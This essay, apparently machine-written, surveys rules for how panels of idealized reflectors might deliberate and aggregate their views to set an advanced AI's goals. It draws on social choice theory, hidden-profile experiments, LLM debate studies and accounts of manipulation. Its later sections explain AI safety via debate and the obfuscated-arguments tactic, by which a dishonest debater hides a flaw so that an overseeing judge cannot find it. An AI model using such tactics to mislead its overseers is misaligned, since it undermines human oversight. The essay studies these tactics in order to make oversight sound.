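# Deliberation and aggregation rules for groups of idealized reflectors

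## What a panel of idealized reflectors is and what its rules must achieve

A panel of idealized reflectors is a proposed way of deciding what a very capable AI system should aim for. The designers choose a group of people and record the state those people are in at a given moment. These people, or faithful computer models of them, are the reflectors. They start from the recorded state and think for a long time under good conditions. The AI then serves whatever the group concludes, rather than a list of values written into it by the designers.

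The designers specify a group of people rather than the values those people hold today, because present values contain errors that their owners would correct if they had the chance. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference article on the best-known proposal in this family, illustrates the danger with the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to maximize glorious deaths in battle. If they had instead told it to follow what they would want after reconsidering, their descendants would have had a way to escape that goal.

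An AI that must serve whatever people come to want could, in principle, change them until they want something easy to provide. Recording their starting state in advance also prevents this, provided that nobody interferes afterwards. The panel therefore needs protected reflection, meaning reflection shielded from outside pressure, competition and tampering.

The design for a single reflector could stop there, but a group also needs a protocol, the full set of rules for who may say what to whom, when, and how the group reaches its decision. The part of the protocol that combines the members' final judgements into one decision is the aggregation rule. Somebody must also choose the members, since even a good procedure doesn't determine who they should be. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, treats proposals of this kind as exercises in social choice, the study of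 how to combine many people's views into one, and points out that they raise hard questions about how to define the society whose views count.

### From extrapolated wishes to a definite process

The idea took its modern form in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The essay begins with a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same reasoning to all of humanity. An AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together".

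That last phrase matters for the design of a panel. Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate people in contact with one another, as they ordinarily develop, rather than each person alone. He also outlined an aggregation rule, though without a formula. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes cohered, and coherence depended on how strongly and clearly people held their wishes as well as on how many held them. A weak, confused preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. Steering the world into one narrow future would take more agreement than ruling a narrow future out.

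Arbital proposes that the AI should leave alone matters on which people's wishes do not cohere. If nearly everyone, on reflection, wants not to be killed by a runaway machine but people still differ over pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the killing and let people choose their own toppings. This works well for pizza but less well when only one side can get its way, because leaving the matter alone is also an outcome, and some people will like it much better than others do.

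Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, restated the proposal as a system for discovering which goals people would want on reflection, instead of programming in a particular moral theory. Tarleton also described a variant in which the AI extrapolates each individual separately, and the extrapolated individuals then negotiate a common goal. They interact only after extrapolation is complete, whereas in Yudkowsky's version people grow up together.

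Both versions leave open what exactly the AI should compute. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, tries to specify this. Its title uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying an AI's values through a procedure that would find them. In Christiano's construction, an emulation of one human sits in a hypothetical environment with access to enormous resources, and the AI adopts whatever values the emulated person eventually settles on. To Christiano's knowledge, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though Christiano did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. The construction matters for the design of panels because it specifies who reflects and in what state that person starts.

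### Why idealized people may still disagree

Even a single person may need an aggregation rule. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, the philosopher David Sobel (1994) rejects as unworkable the view that what is good for someone is whatever that person would prefer if fully informed. One of his objections, called "too many voices", is that a person's outlook changes over a lifetime, so the fully informed version of someone at twenty may give different advice from the fully informed version of the same person at sixty. Picking one of them looks arbitrary. The assumption that they all agree is substantial and needs its own defence, and combining their advice requires some way of weighing one version's advice against another's.

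Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson responded in 2013 with a model that keeps the many voices. An AI simulates many versions of one person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths of development, and some of those versions form a parliament that votes and trades. Muehlhauser and Williamson conceded that this might fail as a definition of what is good for a person, but argued that an AI needs only a reasonably accurate way of finding out what is good. The model also avoids another of Sobel's worries, that a single adviser would have to live every possible life, forgetting each before starting the next, and might go mad on remembering them all.

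The parliament reply has its own drawbacks. No member has lived every life, so members may misjudge the lives they haven't lived. If most paths of development end in insanity, filling seats at random will give most of them to insane members. The reply also turns a problem about one person into a problem about a group, and the group needs rules.

The case for such rules is even stronger when the reflectors are different people. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2016) examines theories on which moral facts consist in what a community of idealized advisers would prefer. He points out that anyone who holds such a theory and allows more than one adviser must either show that the advisers would necessarily rank the alternatives identically or supply a rule for when their rankings differ.

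The philosopher Michael Smith took the first option, arguing that fully rational people converge in their desires. On his account, a desire is rational partly because its owner has a justification for it that other people could also see as a justification. If two advisers shared all the relevant information and knew each other to be rational, but had different desires, neither could regard their own desire as justified to the other.

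Adler replies that the argument works only if a justification may not refer to the person giving it. Suppose one adviser prefers Renaissance painting because it fits the aesthetic values she has held since childhood, and another prefers modern painting for the same kind of reason. Each can know everything about the other and find no mistake. Requiring impartiality does not obviously help. Sarah, in Adler's example, can set aside her own place in society and still favour much higher taxes for the sake of equality, even if they substantially reduce overall well-being, because equality fits her deepest values. Adler grants that one may reasonably hold Smith's demanding view of rationality, but one may also reasonably reject it. Designers who cannot tell which view is right should not make the outcome depend on convergence.

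Adler's paper also contains a theorem that shows how hard the remaining problem is. Suppose that there are at least three options and that the advisers might rank them in any combination of ways. Adler then asks for four things:

- If every adviser strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- If every adviser finds one option at least as good as another, so does the collective ranking.
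- Every adviser counts equally.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how the advisers rank those two.

Only the Unanimity Rule meets all four conditions. Under this rule, one option ranks at least as high as another only when every adviser ranks it at least as high. If two advisers have opposite strict preferences about a pair of options, the two options are incomparable, however many other advisers share one of those preferences.

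Incomparability may be an acceptable result in a theory of what morality consists in, but a panel has to produce a decision, so its designers will have to relax at least one condition or assumption. Adler considers relaxing the fourth condition, and also the assumption that only the order of each adviser's preferences matters, not their strength.

### What talk can resolve

How much work the aggregation rule has to do depends on what kind of disagreement is left when it comes into play.

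Disagreements about facts are the easiest to resolve. Fred gives up box A as soon as he looks inside. Arbital describes two scientists who disagree widely about the mass of the electron but both accept the experimental method, so they could agree, before either knows the result, to let an investigation settle the matter. Reflectors in this position need shared evidence and enough time.

People who agree on the facts can also disagree because one of them has not considered an argument or has accepted a bad one. Arbital gives the example of a person bent on revenge against a rival family, who might drop the plan after a long conversation about what revenge does to civilizations over time. Talking can help here, though less reliably than with disagreements about facts, because no instrument measures whether an argument is sound and a listener may reject a good one.

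People can also differ in their final values, the things they care about for their own sake. Suppose Sarah meets someone who cares only about total well-being. They agree about what the tax would do, and each understands the other's reasoning and can find no error in it. They have no mistakes left to correct, but talking further might still help them find a compromise.

In practice, these kinds of disagreement are hard to tell apart. A dispute that seems to be about final values may be resolvable by an argument nobody has thought of yet. A protocol that moves to a vote too early will therefore lock in mistakes the reflectors would have corrected, and one that waits for complete agreement may never finish.

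All of this assumes that the participants can change their minds, which is not true of every group in the literature. Bostrom (2009) sketched a parliament in which moral theories send delegates in proportion to how probable one thinks each theory is, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) developed the idea. A delegate is a negotiator with fixed aims who speaks for a moral theory or a person. Delegates can trade votes and invent compromises, but the delegate for utilitarianism cannot come to think that utilitarianism is false, while a reflector can. Results about delegates therefore apply to reflectors mainly once the reflectors have stopped revising their views. Until then, reflectors have the advantage that reasons can change their views, but this openness may also leave them vulnerable to other kinds of influence.

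### Good and bad ways of moving a decision

Persuasion is changing someone's mind by giving them reasons or evidence they can assess. For example, one reflector shows another that a forecast depends on an arithmetic error, and the other redoes the calculation and agrees.

Manipulation changes a listener's mind by bypassing or exploiting their judgement. A reflector who has noticed that a colleague gives way when frightened might describe one remote danger repeatedly, in lurid detail, until the colleague stops weighing how likely it is. This is manipulation even if the description is true, because the speaker relies on the colleague's fear rather than on the evidence.

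Domination occurs when one reflector or faction settles the outcome by status, airtime, numbers or threats rather than by the quality of its reasons. It can happen without anyone changing their mind, as when a majority ends the discussion because it already has the votes. A revered member to whom everyone else defers also dominates the panel, even if they don't intend to.

Strategic misrepresentation means misreporting one's beliefs or preferences to shift the group's decision. For example, a member might call a compromise worthless even though they find it acceptable, hoping the others will offer something better.

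A good protocol lets reflectors persuade one another with arguments but blocks other kinds of influence, such as manipulation. This is difficult because both travel through the same channels. Preventing the reflectors from communicating would protect them from one another's manipulation, but it would also cut them off from one another's arguments. Similarly, a rule that accounts for how strongly people feel can protect a minority with a lot at stake, but it also gives everyone a motive to exaggerate.

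### A panel of nine

An invented panel of nine reflectors illustrates these problems. Its members have finished reflecting and now differ only in their final values. Five belong to camp A, three to B and one to C. Each camp has a different favourite among the options P, Q and R, and a fourth option, M, is a compromise.

| Option | Worth to A (5 members) | Worth to B (3 members) | Worth to C (1 member) |
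|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| M | 70 | 70 | 60 |

The numbers are utilities, which represent how strongly each camp prefers some outcomes to others. Each camp has its own scale, with its favourite at 100 and its least preferred outcomes at 0. The numbers in between are defined by lotteries, which each camp values at the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' utilities. A lottery with a 70% chance of P and a 30% chance of Q is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70 to camp A. M is also worth 70 to A, so its members would be indifferent between that lottery and M for certain. The member of camp C would give up a 60% chance of R for M, but not a 65% chance.

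Scores cannot be compared between camps. Doubling every number in A's column would describe the same preferences, so A and B may not gain equally from M even though both score it at 70. The same difficulty arises between moral theories. Newberry and Ord note that there is no widely accepted method for comparing how much is at stake under different theories.

We can judge whether a change is a Pareto improvement without such a comparison, because it only has to make at least one party better off and no party worse off. Suppose the panel were about to toss a fair coin between P and Q. The toss is worth 50 to A, 50 to B and nothing to C, while M is worth 70, 70 and 60, so replacing the toss with M is a Pareto improvement. Replacing P with M is not, because A would drop from 100 to 70. None of the four options is a Pareto improvement on any other, and whichever one the panel picks, at least one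 camp would have preferred something else.

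## Deciding whether and when the reflectors should talk

The nine reflectors in the example had finished thinking. Before that, any of them could have missed a fact or accepted a bad argument, and whether anyone caught the mistake would have depended on which of them could talk to each other.

Designers can choose between three basic arrangements. In the first, the reflectors work separately and the aggregation rule pools their final judgements. In the second, they discuss everything from the start. In the third, each reflector thinks alone and records a judgement, they exchange judgements and reasons, and then each makes a second judgement in private. The third arrangement follows the pattern of the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s for combining expert forecasts.

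### Why independent errors cancel

Suppose the reflectors have to estimate how many people a policy would harm. Part of each reflector's error is shared by everyone, perhaps because they all learned the subject from the same flawed book, and the rest is unique to that reflector. When we average the estimates, the individual parts tend to cancel, because some make the estimate too high and others too low. Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged, because it is the same in every estimate.

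How much averaging helps depends on the correlation between the judges' errors, written ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Take n equally reliable judges whose errors each have variance σ² (the average squared error), with the same correlation between every pair. The variance of their average is σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). Adding judges shrinks only the second term. Put differently, n correlated judges are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones:

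| Number of judges | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.2 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size is worth at most two independent judges.

Votes behave similarly. If nine judges each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 73% of the time. If they instead all follow the same cue half the time, and that cue is right 60% of the time, the majority's accuracy drops to about 67%. Even an infinitely large panel would then be right only 80% of the time. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof by Estornell and Liu that majority voting among AI models with highly correlated errors can systematically lock in wrong answers.

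The main argument for keeping reflectors apart, at least at first, is that their agreement is stronger evidence if they reach it independently. A conclusion shared by nine people who have never met is better supported than one shared by nine people who have spent ten years in the same seminar. But isolation can't remove errors that the reflectors shared from the start, so a panel drawn from one profession, or modelled with one faulty technique, may provide much less evidence than its size suggests.

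The argument also assumes that there is a right answer, so it doesn't apply once camps A and B differ only in their final values.

### What isolated judges miss

Separate judgement works badly when the reflectors hold different evidence. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people deciding whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each therefore votes to convict. If they had talked, they could have found that there were three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones. This can't be worked out from three votes of "guilty" alone.

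Reflectors also need one another as critics. People tend to test evidence against their own view more thoroughly than evidence for it. A reflector working alone is therefore likely to miss flaws in her own arguments that someone who disagrees with her would have a better chance of finding.

People often fail to pool what they know when they talk. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", tasks in which the facts everyone knows favour a worse option, while each member holds only a few of the facts that favour the best one. In the original experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students chose between three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every member read all the information, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In 38 other groups, each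 member saw only two of A's good points, but the four members together had all eight. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though the researchers had told everyone that the others might have different information.

Part of the explanation is probability. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. In a group of four, a fact that everyone knows then has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of coming up, while a fact that only one member knows has a 30% chance. In a group of nine, the chance for the shared fact rises to 96%, while the other stays at 30%. Stasser and Titus argued that members also tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer, which in a hidden profile is usually the wrong one. A later meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues, summarized in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, confirmed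 that the problem is general. It found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information.

The Delphi pattern does not obviously solve this. The students in the 1985 experiment also recorded private preferences before and after talking, although they had to agree on a group choice in between. In the groups whose partial information pointed towards candidate B, support for A fell from 25% before discussion to 20% after, and support for B rose from 61% to 75%.

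Forming a private judgement first may even do harm. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (2010), Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues gave individuals all the information that a group of three would have held between them, so nothing could get lost in discussion. Some read one member's list and stated a preference before seeing the other two lists, and 25% of them found the best candidate. Others received all three lists at once, and 78% of them found the best candidate. Only 1 in 15 real groups of three, who had to talk, succeeded. The researchers concluded that almost half of all groups would fail at such tasks even if they exchanged everything, because members cling to their first preference.

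Reflectors would have far more time than these students, but extra time before the exchange could make matters worse. Someone who has spent years thinking about partial evidence will have a settled view, whether or not the protocol asks them to write it down. It therefore seems sensible to begin the Delphi pattern by having the reflectors share their evidence before anyone forms a judgement. They would then reflect separately on the full set, record their conclusions and exchange arguments. Sharing evidence first would make their judgements somewhat less independent, since one false report could mislead everybody.

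### Evidence from groups of language models

Nobody has run a panel of idealized reflectors. The nearest available experiments use groups of large language models. Researchers can repeatedly start these models from the same state and control exactly what input each one receives.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave 65 hidden-profile tasks to 15 models. Single models with all the information chose correctly 80.7% of the time, but groups with the information divided among them did so only 30.1% of the time after discussion. On three of the tasks, human groups did better than groups of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, but had the same difficulty. Discussion raised the human groups' accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people with all the information reached 60.4%.

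More discussion did not reliably help. GPT-4.1 groups did best with 15 rounds of discussion and worse with 20. Telling one member of a group to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 89% to 31%.

Requiring full disclosure helped much more. On a set of 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 3.7% of the time after ordinary discussion and 92.6% when every member had to reveal all its information in the first round. Li and colleagues also tried a less demanding protocol, in which each member shared one or two relevant facts per round and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds, each member summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, then voted. This raised accuracy to 80%, which supports having members share evidence before they give their conclusions.

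Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested the case where everyone already has the same evidence. They gave groups of five copies of the same model seven sets of questions, ranging from arithmetic to medicine. In the voting condition, the copies answered separately and the most common answer won. In the debate condition, they read one another's answers and revised their own for several rounds before the vote. The table gives average accuracy when every copy could see all the others' answers.

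| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which each agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with six counts for the right answer and four for a wrong one gives the right answer with a probability of 60%. After each round, the agent adds one count for every answer it has seen. If the five agents it listens to also each have a 60% chance of being right, it can expect to add three right answers and two wrong ones, giving it nine right counts out of 15, which is still 60%. The theorem is that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present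 value, whenever that belief equals the average belief of the agents it listens to. Some discussions lead towards the truth and others away from it, with no gain on average.

In the experiments, too, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, but the final vote got worse. The debate probably made the agents' errors more alike, so fewer of them cancelled out in the vote.

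However, the theorem assumes that agents only count answers and never judge whether one argument is better than another. If they could judge arguments, right answers would spread more easily than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues simulated an extreme case by freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. With five rounds of debate, Qwen's accuracy rose to 82.9%. Nobody could use this method in practice, because it requires knowing the answer in advance, but it suggests what discussion could achieve among agents who recognize a good argument.

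Follow-up work identified more realistic ways of avoiding the neutral result. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that belief in the right answer drifts upwards if agents give more weight to confident answers and confidence correlates with correctness. More diverse first answers also help because they make the group more likely to start with a correct one. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proves that belief drifts similarly when training makes agents' critiques favour the truth. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), a small older model gained little from debate over voting, while a newer model of similar size gained persistently under the same protocol.

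So the claim that discussion adds nothing to voting holds for agents who can't tell good arguments from bad. Reflectors should be better at this than small language models, at least on factual questions. This is harder to judge on moral questions, because there are no known correct answers to check against.

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. Each model first answered alone. Pairs or trios of copies then discussed the same dilemmas for six rounds, and each copy gave a final rating in private. When the dilemma involved directly harming someone, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, the odds of a higher acceptability rating were about 1.8 times as great after group discussion as for models answering alone. Ratings did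 not change significantly for dilemmas with indirect harm, such as flipping a switch.

Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because they pay more attention to consequences. The reasons for the shift varied across models. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a rule when the benefits were large, while Llama 3.3 groups also became more accepting of some actions with the worst overall outcomes, which is hard to call better reasoning. The copies had no private evidence to exchange, so the discussion must have changed their judgements. Letting reflectors talk may therefore skew the result, perhaps especially when a panel consists of several copies of one person.

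The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to real panels, whose members would differ more than copies of a model do and would have much longer to reconsider. Models may also agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports more consensus in model groups than in the human groups they were imitating.

### Whether competition keeps deliberation honest

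In 2021, Christiano argued that reflection should be shielded from competition. He said that competition pushes people towards whatever beliefs and habits help them win, while deliberation lets them become who they want to be and hold views they really believe. He proposed that people let AI systems earn money for them, fight for them and protect them, so that they could work out what they want without competition affecting their conclusions.

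Christiano did not expect the separation to be complete, because people who talk in order to learn from one another can also manipulate one another. He acknowledged that competition currently provides a sanity check on people's thinking, and that losing it would be scary.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI and philosophy, pressed this last point, suggesting that deliberation may have progressed as far as it has only because of competition. He argues that the intellectual norms of the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match European living standards. Without such pressure, norms of reasoning might drift at random, as clothing fashions do, and nobody knows how to prevent it.

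Dai thought that more than half of the future's potential value could easily be lost to bad deliberation. Christiano guessed that 10% would be lost to "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to "hard" ones. He thought competitive discipline might halve the first loss but would do little about most of the second. These are personal guesses with little evidence behind them. Christiano saw little empirical support for permanent backsliding. Dai replied that direct evidence about the far future is hard to get, and pointed to what he saw as severe backsliding already under way.

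*The Long (Self-)Correction* (Wei Dai, 2026) lists ways in which people are unready to reflect well. For example, plausible philosophical arguments can lead them astray even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. If Dai is even partly right, a panel protected from manipulation still needs some other check on its reasoning, and total isolation would remove the most obvious one, which is correction by other people. One commenter on the essay replied that "self-correction" often comes from others. In the commenter's view, moral progress happens as ideas spread through a large network of people with different blind spots, who point out one another's errors. The commenter doubted that even hundreds of like-minded people in one place could replace such a network.

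One possible response is to divide the panel into several groups that deliberate separately and later criticize one another's conclusions. Members could still challenge each other within their group, and the groups' errors would stay more independent than those of a single large assembly. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has argued for a long period of reflection before humanity takes irreversible steps, warned in reply to Dai that formalizing the process could make it easier to get stuck in a trap. Giving the groups somewhat different rules would reduce that risk, because a trap built into one set of rules would not affect every group.

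## Allowing persuasion while limiting manipulation: structured debate

A panel that lets its reflectors talk might try to prevent manipulation with an AI filter that reads every message before delivery and blocks those likely to lead the recipient astray. The filter could model what each reflector would naturally say and treat any sudden departure as a sign of tampering, but it might then also block a reflector who has honestly changed her mind. If she has concluded that the panel is ignoring a huge amount of suffering, her message will be surprising and upsetting, and she will want it to change everyone's mind. A manipulator's message could fit the same description. If the filter blocks both, the panel can only reach conclusions that the filter's designers expected.

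Loosening the filter lets patient manipulators through. A manipulator can think of ten ordinary remarks and always make the one that nudges a colleague towards their own view, so they may never send a message that looks wrong by itself.

### Three accounts of manipulation and one story

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, which makes it harder for designers to write a good rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys several accounts and raises serious problems for each.

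Three of them give different answers about this case. Ines, a reflector, supports a policy that would make millions of people slightly richer but give a few hundred a painful, fatal disease. She knows the numbers and the symptoms. A colleague then describes, vividly and accurately, how one patient spent her last month. Ines learns no new facts, but she turns against the policy.

On one account, manipulation bypasses the listener's reason. Taken literally, this covers only influences like hypnosis and subliminal messages. By that standard, Ines's colleague did not manipulate her, because she heard the story and thought about it. But guilt trips don't bypass reason in this sense either, and most people would call them manipulative. A broader definition would count any influence that works by non-rational means. The story might then qualify, but so would graphic warnings about smoking and many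 appeals to the Golden Rule, in which people imagine being on the receiving end of an action. A panel that banned all of these would lose much ordinary moral argument.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the listener isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Ines can see that her colleague is telling the story to change her mind, so by this definition he isn't manipulating her. He would be if he had secretly studied what upsets her and chosen the story for that reason. Designers can apply this definition by requiring speakers to disclose their aims and methods. Disclosure does little against nagging or peer pressure, though, because these work even when everyone can see them.

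The philosopher Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them, for instance by producing a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much attention to something minor. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but rejects it. On Noggle's account, whether the story tricked Ines depends on whether her reaction fits the facts. The story may have corrected her if she had been treating the deaths as an entry in a table, but it may have distorted her judgement if she has now stopped thinking about the millions who would gain.

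This seems closest to the right question, but answering it with a filter requires knowing how much the deaths should count against the gains, which is what the panel has to decide. The alternative is to let the story through and give somebody else the right to reply to it.

### How structured debate works

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way of doing this, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judges between them. They wanted to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) uses Yudkowsky's terms to describe the underlying problem, which is that an AI trained on a supervisor's immediate reactions learns her superficial wishes instead of her extrapolated ones. On a panel, the debaters could be reflectors or AI advocates, and the judge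 could be any reflector whose mind they are trying to change.

In its structured form, a debate runs as follows:

1. Two sides give opposing answers to a question.
2. One side supports its answer with a few short claims that together imply it.
3. The other side challenges whichever claim it thinks is false.
4. The first side supports that claim with smaller ones, and the other side again picks one to challenge.
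5. Once the disputed claim is simple enough, the judge checks it. Whoever is right about it wins.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large piece of software. Its opponent objects that one function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to a single step in that function, then to a library the step relies on, and finally to which version of the library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program. If every claim rests on ten smaller ones and the argument goes five levels deep, the judge checks only one of the 100,000 claims at the bottom.

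The case for debate depends on lying being harder than exposing a lie. Suppose one side defends a false answer. If its supporting claims imply that answer, at least one of them must be false, and an honest opponent only needs to find and challenge that one. The liar must then defend the false claim, and any smaller claims that imply it must also include a false one. The opponent can keep challenging false claims in this way until the judge can see that one is false.

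Irving, Christiano and Amodei also proved a mathematical version of this. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which computer scientists think includes many problems far too hard for the judge alone.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions and added rules as debaters found ways around the existing ones. Dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later picked whichever meaning suited them. The remedy, designed for AI debaters, is to save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. Its opponent can later question the copy, which has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute. Debaters also combined true claims in a misleading way, so Barnes and Christiano let the opponent challenge the overall implication as well as the individual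 claims.

That last rule helps in Ines's case. Her colleague's story contains no false sentence, but an opponent can challenge the step from "this patient suffered terribly" to "the policy is wrong" and ask how the suffering compares with the benefits to millions of others. Ines still hears the story, and nobody has to decide whether it was manipulative.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The argument that lying is harder depends on the honest side being able to find the false claim. Barnes and Christiano discovered that a dishonest debater can often prevent this, even when both sides know that a flaw exists. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

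Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it has factors, but not what they are. The dishonest debater says it has none, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would have to find a factor, and nobody has published a fast way to do that on ordinary computers.

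A judge might learn to distrust this trick, but Barnes and Christiano found a general method. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The debater argues for this claim, then repeats the move many times, and ends up either defending something true or having many false claims to build on. Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and they could not reliably tell them apart from honest arguments, which can also be long and complicated. Checking steps at random helps little. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, checking 50 finds it only 5% of the time.

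This matters for honest reflectors too. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be justifiably confident in an answer without being able to write out an argument a layperson could check. A reflector whose sound judgement comes from long experience may therefore lose a debate to someone with a neater argument.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a protocol called prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscation. It no longer requires the opponent to find the false claim:

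1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and supports it with several smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. She supports that claim with smaller ones, Bob estimates those too, and the process repeats.
5. Human judgement settles the claim they reach in the last round.

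Alice earns points when Bob's estimate turns out to be wrong in the direction she named, and she earns more for larger errors. Before the last round, the rules measure his error by comparing his estimate for a claim with what his later estimates imply about it.

Suppose Alice, the prover, makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob, the estimator, knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, he is off by about one point. She gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw, because she can only benefit from errors in Bob's estimates that she can locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation.

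The protocol also rejects some good arguments. Suppose Alice makes an honest argument with 20 steps, all of which have to be true. If Bob gives each step a 95% chance of being true and treats the steps as independent, he gives the whole argument only a 36% chance. Alice can show that he was too pessimistic about any one step, but that earns her very little. The protocol therefore guarantees success for an honest prover only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing whenever each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. For the 20-step argument, ρ is 20. Suppose instead that a conclusion depends on what most studies show, and two thirds of them support it. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4.

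*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or choose one of her claims at random, with suitable probabilities, for further debate. If Alice falsely says that two thirds of the studies support her, at least a quarter of the studies she cites must not support her, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of picking one of those. With five levels of argument, his chance of following falsehoods all the way down is at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. The panel may therefore have to repeat the debate thousands of times, but this is still far less work than checking everything. Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li, Xun and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only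 by asking questions and receiving answers, so cleverer rules of this kind won't make long, fragile arguments easy to check.

This is a drawback for a panel, because philosophical arguments often fail if a single premise does. Reflectors with years to deliberate can read a 20-step argument in full, so they would mainly lose arguments that are both fragile and too long to check.

The theory is also still changing. The July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from how an earlier version defined stability. Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, praised the formal work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is.

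### What the experiments found

Most experiments compare debate with a single adviser, who argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges did better with debate than with an adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In one, Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a passage that the judge could not read. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy further. But the advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage, which suggests that debate helped partly by supplying evidence from it. Reflectors who had already shared their evidence would therefore gain less from debate.

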